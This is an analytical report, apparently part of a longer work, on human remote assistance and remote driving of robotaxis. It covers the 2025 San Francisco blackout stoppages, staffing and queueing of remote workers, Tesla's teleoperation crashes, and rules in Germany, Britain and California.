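These differences are large, and the counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo does the calculation itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so others can repeat the work. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind an earlier version, which included work with the insurer Swiss Re, passed peer review. These results would be unlikely if the remote assistance system regularly caused serious crashes.

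The comparison has limits. Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped, and the human estimate excludes motorways. Police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises its estimate of their injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the estimates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison. Serious crashes are rare enough that the results for a single city are uncertain. In Austin, Waymo had none in 21 million miles, while human drivers would have had three or four over the same distance.

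More importantly for remote assistance, the record counts crashes, not dangerous mistakes. The Austin car passed the school bus without hitting anything, so the incident does not appear. Waymo also leaves out crashes without contact with its car, to match the way police count vehicles, which would exclude the fallen moped rider in San Francisco. The figures also don't separate the workers' contribution from that of the sensors, maps and software. The workers' answers might prevent many crashes, or the cars might do nearly as well by waiting.

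The record also combines years of driving under different versions of the software. Waymo's cars had already covered more than 100 million miles when the August 2025 release made them worse around school buses. Despite a good average over those miles, the release exposed the children in Atlanta to a new fault. If remote workers' answers got worse, the average would not show it until enough of the resulting mistakes had ended in crashes.

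## Hundreds of cars asking at once: the San Francisco blackout

A remote worker can send a car past a school bus by giving a wrong answer, and leaves a car standing in the road by answering late. If hundreds of cars request help at once, many of the answers will be late. Waymo had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city.

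Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. That evening, the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The fullest timeline is the one Waymo (2026) gave in January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state.

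| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and begins parking the cars or calling them back |
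| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The arrangement worked for about five hours. According to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo had some reason to keep operating when the requests surged. The Voice of San Francisco reports that PG&E underestimated how long the outage would last, and that Waymo's protocol was to finish trips in progress rather than cancel them. But the company had known since mid-afternoon that the outage was serious enough to disrupt its depot.

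### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

City officials and journalists have said that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The figure appears in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a March hearing by city supervisors, and in a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. It can't be a count of cars, because Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

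The filing also explains the larger figure. Waymo's cars logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the Commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A company spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, with an average of 1.9 stops per car. Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped.

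The count of stops is a rough measure of the disruption. It includes cars held up in ordinary traffic jams or behind erratic drivers, and Waymo adds that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received without reviewing each case. The count also leaves out a car that blocked a junction for 90 seconds, and treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. The Commission asked how long the stops had lasted, but the filing contains no durations. SFCTA notes that Waymo also declined at the hearing to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

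In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, leaving at most 63 in which someone had to retrieve it. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice, so the accounts agree to within one or two vehicles. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that, at a conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to give the Commission these numbers or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

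### The queue on the telephone

The city's emergency staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through faster by contacting Waymo's executives.

SFCTA counts at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The ambulance might have been late anyway, because the streets were already gridlocked. But firefighters may have to make a phone call to get a robotaxi moved, whereas they can tell a human driver directly. Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department told supervisors that his crews can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they get through, its remote workers sometimes can't move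 the car.

The confirmations were meant to make the cars safer at dark junctions. During the blackout, they created work for dispatchers and firefighters, who had more urgent things to do. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance".

The blackout also raises doubts about whether these cars were working at Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe stop without a person's help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that Level 3 is arguably the better label if a car waits for remote assistance by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. On that view, the remote worker has the role of the Level 3 driver, who must respond to a takeover request, but each worker is shared by dozens of cars.

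### How a small shortage makes a long wait

An invented example shows how quickly a staff can fall behind. Suppose that 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request. Together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 170 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. The next car to ask will wait

600 / 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

even though demand is only about a fifth higher than the staff can handle. The wait also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to 120 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes half an hour to clear.

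If 70 workers had each taken 30 seconds to answer a request, they could have handled 140 requests a minute. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, they could have answered them all in 50 minutes. If all the crossings had taken place in the hour before Waymo suspended service, the cars would still have sent only 117 requests a minute. So in reality, the answers must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 workers were free, or the cars sent many more requests than they made crossings.

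All of these are plausible. A worker viewing a gridlocked junction may have to wait for a gap before telling the car to go. The same staff also serves cars in other cities, and not every worker is qualified for every type of question. Waymo has not published that evening's requests or response times, so outsiders can't tell whether it needed more workers, quicker answers or cars that made fewer requests.

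Some of the requests probably came from robotaxis stuck behind others that were waiting for an answer, since a blocked car may ask for help itself. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, describes Waymo cars travelling in a long line in which, if the first doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

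If each request leads on average to r further requests, and r is less than 1, the total is

total requests = original requests / (1 − r)

The 70 workers could comfortably answer 120 original requests a minute. But if one in five requests causes another, r is 0.2 and the total rises to 150 a minute, more than the workers can handle. When they answer quickly, r stays close to zero because the first car leaves before another pulls up behind it. As the wait gets longer, more cars pull up, r rises, and the extra requests lengthen the wait further. The queue stops growing only when most of the cars in the area are already waiting.

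Answering requests in the order they arrive can make this worse, because a worker may spend time on a car that is boxed in by three others. Smith suspects that many companies have inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests, and that poor handling could cause longer delays than understaffing alone. He wrote this within days of the blackout and labelled it speculation.

### Why average demand is a poor guide

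On an ordinary day, a large fleet is easier to staff than a small one. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, at unrelated times, and that each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 25 workers will be busy. The cars will need more than 40 workers at once only about 0.2% of the time, so a company with 40 could reasonably think it had plenty.

If a power cut made 800 of the cars each send a request every three minutes, that city alone would need 133 workers. Over an hour, the cars would send 16,000 additional requests, less than 0.1% of the 26 million that the fleet sends in a year. A manager who looked at annual averages would hardly see the surge.

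Most models of remote supervision assume ordinary conditions. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors watching automated cars merge onto a motorway. The cars arrive at random and independently of one another, and the supervision they need grows more slowly than the number of cars. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), one team covering three counties needs fewer people than three separate teams, because demand rarely peaks in all three counties at once.

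Sharing staff across cities helps during a blackout in one city, because workers who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix can answer questions from cars in San Francisco. The cars in Phoenix may then have to wait too. Sharing doesn't help when a problem affects the whole fleet, such as a faulty software update.

When customers arrive one by one, a service can grow without adding staff in proportion. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) proves that this advantage disappears as batches get bigger, so a batch of twice the size needs about twice the staff. The paper applies its model to driverless taxis, using data from New York cabs and from test reports by the robotaxi company Cruise. In the model, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs no more than one worker per car even when 500 requests arrive at once. But at close to one worker per car, a company would have little reason to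 replace its drivers.

More than a year before the blackout, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used queueing theory to argue that developers' remote staff could not keep vehicles moving in an emergency that stopped them across a wide area.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

How many vehicles one person can supervise depends mostly on what the person has to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a 2016 series of studies with experienced military operators, one person could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones with the right displays and automation. When operators also had to manage the drones' missions and cameras, the limit was about three. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, a 2020 drone experiment, participants similarly coped fairly well with three aircraft but found it harder with more than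 six, partly because they had to keep track of how the aircraft affected one another.

A robotaxi's remote worker usually has less to do, since the car looks after itself between requests. Robotics researchers estimate a person's capacity for such work with a formula they call fan-out:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle runs unaided / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a car drives for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one worker can look after 21 cars. If the car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests help at each one, the same worker can look after five, and 829 cars would need 166 workers. In both cases, the formula overstates how many cars one worker can handle, because it assumes that requests never overlap.

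In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 people guided simulated automated cars through roadworks, with up to four cars requesting help at once. Participants tried three ways of instructing the cars and preferred planning a path to steering the car towards successive points or along a trajectory. More requests did not clearly make their results more erratic, and they were more satisfied with two requests than with one. The researchers note that participants were alert and rested. They expect the limit on simultaneous requests to depend less on the person than on how long a car can safely be left alone and how many missed requests a company will accept.

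Dark junctions are a hard case by that standard because a car waiting at the front of a queue soon holds up the traffic behind it, while one waiting beside roadworks may not block anyone.

How busy people are may predict their performance better than the number of vehicles they handle. In an experiment published in 2007, Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Those with 16 performed worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. If remote assistance is similar, the 70 workers in the invented example would start making more mistakes at about 98 requests a minute, well before any queue formed, so a company that tracked only response times would miss the problem.

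Control centres can protect workers from dividing their attention. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a fleet manager who watches many vehicles and passes problems to remote operators, each of whom deals with one vehicle at a time. Waymo's pool works in much the same way. Because workers see one question at a time, they can give it their full attention however many cars are waiting. An overload therefore mainly causes delays, unless workers start to rush.

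Staffing depends heavily on how much delay is acceptable. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models lorries that people drive remotely, which occupies a worker for a whole journey. If lorries could wait 10 to 15 minutes on average for a driver, 45 drivers per 100 lorries were enough to complete more than 95% of the distance on schedule. That wait is acceptable for a lorry in a depot but not for a taxi stopped in the middle of a junction.

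### Four ways to shorten the queue

Waymo could have reduced the delays by having its cars send fewer requests, adding workers, answering urgent requests first, or taking cars off the road sooner. The table shows how each remedy would affect the hypothetical queue of 170 requests a minute.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | What it demands of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cars send 30% fewer requests | No backlog forms | Nothing |
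| 15 more workers | Backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink | Trained staff must be ready at short notice |
| Triage, with 20 urgent requests a minute going first | Urgent cars wait seconds; after 20 minutes others wait 5 minutes instead of 4.3 | Someone, or some software, must judge urgency |
| Parking the cars after 10 minutes | Backlog peaks at 300 instead of 600 | Managers must decide early, and passengers lose their rides |

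Waymo says it has done some of each. It has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing, its representatives also described a triage system, more training for the people who answer the hotline, and better staffing for major incidents. They would not say how many staff Waymo would add or when, and several supervisors remained unconvinced.

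Adding staff is probably the weakest remedy, though it is the most obvious. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told supervisors that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of workers to match. Waymo presumably could do this to some extent in December, and it was not enough. Reserve workers also face the problem Bainbridge described, since their first question in weeks may come during a citywide emergency. Keeping them permanently on duty could make them less vigilant. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*, a 2021 review of remote operation, describes this risk in shifts with few requests.

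Triage doesn't let operators answer more requests, but it lets them choose which cars wait. This is especially important when a few of those cars are in front of a fire engine. Operators need to know which cars those are, and in December the people who could have told them were waiting on hold.

Suspending service sooner would have cost Waymo little, because it lost the evening's business anyway. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports his view. Waymo acted 55 minutes after requests surged and almost three hours after it had begun returning cars because of the blackout. Stopping new bookings at 3 p.m. while letting passengers finish their trips would have left far fewer cars on the road at 5 p.m.

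Suspending service also has drawbacks. People need transport in a blackout, and a passenger may be less safe on a dark street than in a slow car. The empty cars also have to return to their depots, passing more dark signals on the way. Waymo dealt with this by having them pull over and park, then bringing them back in groups.

### What the confirmations were for

Waymo says it set up the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This remedy shortens the queue the most, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution.

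A car may mistake a working signal for a dead one, perhaps because the sun is behind it, and drive through a red light after stopping briefly. When a blackout is known to have cut power to most signals, a report of a dark signal is much less likely to be wrong. Suppose the software recognises every dark signal but misreads one working signal in 10,000 as dark, and that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 really is dark. In a million crossings, it will report about 100 dark signals correctly and 100 wrongly. Half of its reports are false, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a million crossings where 80% of the signals have lost power, it will report 800,000 correctly and 20 wrongly, or one error in 40,000 reports. A person checking all of these would be unlikely to improve on that and would probably introduce errors.

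These numbers are invented, but they support Waymo's approach of dropping confirmations inside a marked region and keeping them elsewhere. The approach is weakest at the edge of the region and in the minutes after the power returns, when a junction's traffic lights may be working again while the map still shows them as dark.

The other danger is that someone may be directing traffic at a dark signal, as police officers did at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may set off when its turn comes, against the officer's instruction. A remote worker looking at the camera images might notice the officer.

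On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced two recalls, one of them concerning manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles and that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Officers often direct traffic this way during outages and large events, as Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

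Nothing published so far links the recall to the reduction in confirmations, and the cars might have made the same mistakes before. But the recall does show that the software was weak at one of the things a worker could have checked. A better rule would let a car in a blackout cross an ordinary dark junction without requesting confirmation, and have it request one only when it detects a person in the road who might be directing traffic. Workers would then receive far fewer requests, in the cases where their check is most useful. They would have to answer quickly, though, because an officer's signal can change within seconds.

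### Mass stoppages in 2026

Later stoppages had other causes, so they have not directly tested Waymo's remedies. On 31 March, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that more than 100 cars froze, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

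The Wuhan police blamed a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reported the next day, when the cause was still under investigation. If the police are right, the cars had lost something they all depended on, and asking fewer questions would not have helped. A company facing such a failure needs people who can reach the cars in person, because a passenger on an elevated road can't safely get out and walk.

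Waymo's next large stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026. More than 30 of its cars became stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that some cars ran out of charge and that one drove over a lit firework and burned.

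The traffic signals were working, so a map of blackouts would not have helped. But Waymo knew the date of the fireworks and could have kept its cars away from the area or limited how many went there. City officials had proposed a similar measure in March, which was to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. The company's representative said at the hearing that he couldn't commit to it. *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that several more cars stalled in November, when heavy rain flooded the city's streets.

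The city can do little about this alone, because state agencies regulate robotaxis. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, which would have saved the dispatcher most of those 53 minutes. The law doesn't require that the person who answers be able to move the car. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission needed to address in its current rule-making.

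Later in July, Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wants companies to prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy their cars at major events. A company could prove it is ready for blackouts by running a drill that replays several hundred requests to its remote staff within a few minutes. It would then give the regulator the waiting times and the share of wrong answers.

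## Driving a stuck car from a distance: Tesla's remote operators

After the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve in person about 60 Waymo cars that could not drive on. Tesla can do some of this work remotely. If one of its robotaxis gets stuck, an employee in an office can steer, accelerate and brake it directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes while remote workers were driving.

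Tesla told Senator Markey in a March 2026 reply that its remote operators can drive a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A car stopped in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance or be hit from behind, and anyone who walks out to retrieve it faces the same traffic. Remote driving shortens the wait, but the operator can't see the scene directly or feel the car move.

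Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, is harder to recover on site. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and has no permanently attached steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A police officer might be able to drive a stalled Model Y out of the way, but can't simply do the same with a Cybercab.

### From the request to the first movement

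Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. When a car requests help, software assigns the car to a worker, who has not been watching it and can't connect to it at will. The worker can advise the car, change its route, restart its computer or nudge it forwards or backwards. The worker may drive the car only if none of this helps.

According to Tesla's letter, the car must be stationary before the worker takes direct control, although another passage gives the limit as 2 mph (3 km/h). The car checks its connection quality and its own condition before it accepts commands, and it limits speed and acceleration. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road leaves the worker much less to do, because the car creeps forward with its wheels at a fixed angle.

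Tesla's remote workers take over a car that is standing still, so they avoid the hardest part of a Level 3 driver's job, which is taking over a car that is already moving fast. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed seven to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were. A remote worker can usually take that long, unless the car is blocking a junction or a fire engine.

The remote operator drives only where the software could not cope, such as in dead ends, narrow gaps and roadworks. Driving there can depend on details such as the height of a kerb or the distance between the bumper and a parked car, which a driver in the car could get out and check.

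The operators are Tesla employees in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, who must have held an American driving licence for at least three years. Tesla trains them in the classroom, at the wheel and on simulated cases. It also audits a random sample of their work and takes operators off duty for coaching if they make mistakes because of a lack of knowledge. A typical shift includes seven and a half hours of active work.

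Markey had also asked for details of every crash in which a remote worker played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter, although two such crashes had already happened.

### Five crashes under remote driving

Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Tesla writes the descriptions of its own crashes, and until May 2026 it withheld them as confidential business information.

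| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Who was aboard | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph (13 km/h) | Safety monitor | One, minor |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) | Safety monitor | None reported |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) | No passengers | None reported |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | No passengers | None reported |
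| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | No passengers | None reported |

In the first crash, the car had stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor requested support. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* quotes Tesla as saying that the remote worker "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned towards the left side of the street. The car mounted the kerb and hit the fence. The monitor did not need to stay in hospital, according to Wired's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

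The second crash happened at night and also began with a monitor's request, for help with navigation. According to Tesla's description in NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the worker took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade, scraping the car's front left wing and tyre.

Both times, a Tesla employee was already in the Model Y as a monitor and could presumably have moved to the driver's seat and driven on with a direct view of the kerb or the barricade. The two remote drives therefore did not save anyone a wait for help on site. Tesla may have been preparing to operate without monitors, which it began to do that January.

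In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), it went onto a grassy slope while a worker was helping it get out. It then hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" as the worker tried to recover it. The crash happened in the early afternoon in clear weather.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, describes the two August crashes. In Dallas, a car was wedged between a concrete mixer on its right and a parked SUV on its left, and it touched the SUV when a worker drove it forward. In Austin, a worker steering a car between a dumpster and a utility pole in an alley hit the dumpster.

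The first two cars were travelling close to Tesla's 10 mph limit, and the last three at no more than 2 mph. Tesla may have told its workers to slow down, or the later spaces may have been tighter. A car carries about 20 times as much kinetic energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph, so the first two cars could have done much more damage.

Tesla coded the automated driving system as engaged in all five reports, although a person was driving. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, notes that two of the reports also don't list a remote operator in the driver field, so only their written descriptions show that there was one. A researcher who used only the coded fields would have blamed the automation for those two crashes.

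### Why five crashes give no rate

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) repeats the point. This is true, as it would be for any driver, because crash reports contain only crashes. They would leave out a takeover in which a worker backed a car out of a dead end without touching anything.

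The risk of each remote drive is

crash rate = crashes under remote driving / number of remote drives

Tesla has not published the number of remote drives, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, as Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* acknowledges. Five crashes in 500 drives would be a rate of 1%, which is poor at walking or jogging pace, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%.

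Even with that number, the estimate would be imprecise. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a count of five is compatible with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes over the same number of drives. If there had been 5,000 remote drives, the crash risk per drive could plausibly be between 0.03% and 0.23%.

Remote workers almost certainly crashed more often per mile than the automation did, though the comparison is rough. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to the end of September, three of them under remote driving. To match the automation's crash rate, remote workers would have had to drive an eighth of those miles, or about 250,000. At 10 mph or less, that would have taken at least 25,000 hours, which is hard to reconcile with remote driving being a last resort.

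That doesn't show they drove badly, because they drove only where a car was already stuck. It would be fairer to compare them with employees who recover cars from similar places in person, but Tesla has not published figures for those employees either.

In more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead also found no description of a remote worker driving. Waymo's remote workers do not drive the cars, so they make other kinds of mistakes, such as giving the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

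### What delay does to steering and braking

A remote driver sees and responds to events late, because video takes time to reach the office and commands take time to travel back. If each journey takes 150 milliseconds, the median Waymo gave for its American centres, the car responds 0.3 seconds later than it would with the same driver on board. Tesla has not disclosed its delay.

When the worker brakes, the delay makes the car stop later. The effect on steering can be worse. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response tends to turn it further, and by the time the picture shows the car turning, it has turned too far. The driver then corrects in the other direction and may overshoot again.

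In 2019, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator with various delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to impair their driving, and they became less confident in remote driving during the study. Varying the delay did not make performance significantly worse, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Shorter delays can disrupt precise movements. In a 1993 experiment by Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware, people used a mouse to point at targets on a screen. When the lag rose from 8 to 225 milliseconds, they took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors. Edging a car past a dumpster also requires aiming at a small gap and stopping in the right place, although driving is a different task from pointing a mouse.

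People can compensate for delays if they have time. In experiments published in 1965, William Ferrell found that people operating a mechanical arm remotely with long delays made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made the next one. This takes longer but prevents overcorrection. A worker moving an empty car at 1 mph can drive this way, but one driving at 35 mph in traffic cannot keep stopping to look.

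### A flat picture and no feel for the car

Even without any delay, a remote driver has less information than someone in the driver's seat. Screens make depth harder to judge, and a remote driver can't lean forward to see over the bonnet or open a window to listen. In 2007, Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes reviewed more than 150 papers on remote control and found that flat pictures, low frame rates and the lack of bodily sensation all impaired operators' performance.

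Missing motion cues affect even simple braking. In a 2001 simulator experiment, Isabelle Siegler and colleagues found that people braked harder when the simulator's motion was switched off. The drivers probably could not tell from the picture alone how quickly they were slowing down.

Remote drivers also have trouble with uneven ground. Douglas McGovern of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, reported in 1990 that remote drivers of ground vehicles had misjudged slopes and distances and failed to notice obstacles, and he traced collisions and rollovers to these mistakes. The Houston crash involved both a slope and an unseen obstacle. A driver on board would have felt the car tilt as it left the road and could have got out to check the grass. In the first Austin crash, a driver on board would have felt the wheels hit the kerb and might have braked before the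 fence.

All this adds to the remote driver's workload, because the driver has to work out from pictures and instruments what a driver in the car would feel. Few studies have compared the same drive done from inside the car and from an office, so the difference is hard to measure. Tesla's arrangement also makes the workload uneven, because a worker may wait a long time and then have to steer through a gap that was too difficult for the software.

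### Low speed and automatic braking

The table shows how far a car travels before it stops if the worker needs one second to react, the delay adds 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance added by the delay | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | 5 cm | 24 cm |
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 27 cm | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 8.3 m |
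| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 4.7 m | 51 m |

A 10 mph speed cap removes most of the danger of ordinary city driving. The car can stop in about a sixth of the distance it would need at 35 mph, and it has 8% of the kinetic energy. The operator has more time to recognise a hazard, and a mistake is much less likely to hurt anyone.

But 8.3 metres is nearly two car lengths, which is too far when a fence or barricade is close by. Even at 0.4 mph, the car would roll 24 centimetres before stopping, which may have been more than the space beside the SUV in Dallas. Low speed limits damage more reliably than it prevents contact. Tesla could set the speed cap according to the free space around the car, allowing a worker to drive at 10 mph on an open street but only 1 mph beside a parked vehicle.

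Automatic braking could help more because the car doesn't have to wait for a picture to reach the office and a command to come back. If the car began braking 0.2 seconds after it detected an obstacle, it would stop within 3.4 metres from 10 mph and within about 30 centimetres from 2 mph. The worker would still choose the route but would no longer be the only safeguard able to stop the car in time. Tesla's letter does not list automatic braking among its limits on remote driving. If the five cars had automatic braking, it did not prevent the contact.

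The braking would be limited by the car's own ability to detect obstacles. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes cars that hit a metal chain across an entrance, a trailer hitch sticking into the street and a wooden utility pole while Tesla's software was driving, with no remote driver. Cameras that miss a thin chain may also miss a stump in long grass. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers minor collisions involving a Tesla feature that lets owners summon an empty car. It links the damage to limits in how the system monitored its surroundings and to how it responded to blocked cameras or parking gates.

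The other difficulty is that a car may be stuck because its software has classified a gap as too narrow. If the automatic brakes used the same classification, the worker could never drive the car out. Tesla could let the brakes stop the car, then allow the worker to continue after checking the pictures again. The worker would have another decision to make, but could make it while the car was standing still.

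### Germany's remote-driving ordinance

Tesla set its own speed cap and training requirements, but in Germany companies must meet official conditions before anyone can drive a car remotely on public roads. The remote-driving ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It is separate from Germany's law on driverless vehicles and covers cars that a person drives from a control station, whether or not the cars could drive themselves.

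The ordinance therefore suits companies such as Vay, a Berlin firm that began using remote drivers in Las Vegas in 2024 to deliver rental cars to customers. Vay's drivers work in moving traffic at normal city speeds, so they can't move the car a metre and wait to see the result. They depend on a good view and a fast connection much more than Tesla's workers do.

Under the ordinance, the control station must give the remote driver the view and controls needed to drive the vehicle safely. The authorities check this before the service starts, and must also approve the company's proposed operating area. The remote driver needs a driving licence and training for the task, and has the legal duties of a driver. Tesla also requires a licence and training, but it decides for itself what the training covers and who has passed.

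The connection must be secure and reliable, and if it fails, the vehicle must stop safely on its own, because a remote driver who has lost the link can't brake. Tesla's letter describes a check on the connection before the car accepts commands, but not what the car does if the link fails during a manoeuvre. At 10 mph, a car that held its speed would travel nine metres in two seconds without a driver.

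Approving an area in advance also lets a company measure mobile coverage on the roads it will use and avoid those with a weak signal. Tesla can do the same for its planned routes, but a stuck car may have left its route for an alley or car park where nobody tested the signal. If the connection fails Tesla's check, the remote operator can't take over and the car has to wait for help on site.

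## Rules that assign or limit the operator's work: Britain, Germany, California and China

Tesla and Waymo largely decide for themselves how many people are available to help their cars and how quickly those people must respond. Four governments have begun to make some of these decisions. Britain has decided who is responsible for the driving, and Germany has listed the tasks of a qualified person who responds to the car. California sets deadlines for companies, and China limits how many cars one person may look after.

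### Britain: immunity until the takeover request runs out

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an approved self-driving feature is switched on. The user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. Each approved vehicle has a company that is responsible for its driving, and a public register will name that company, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau.

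The immunity covers how the car drives, including its lights and signals. It doesn't cover the user-in-charge's condition or qualifications, so prosecutors could still charge one who was drunk or had no licence. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by the British transport safety council PACTS, adds that the user-in-charge remains responsible for keeping the car roadworthy.

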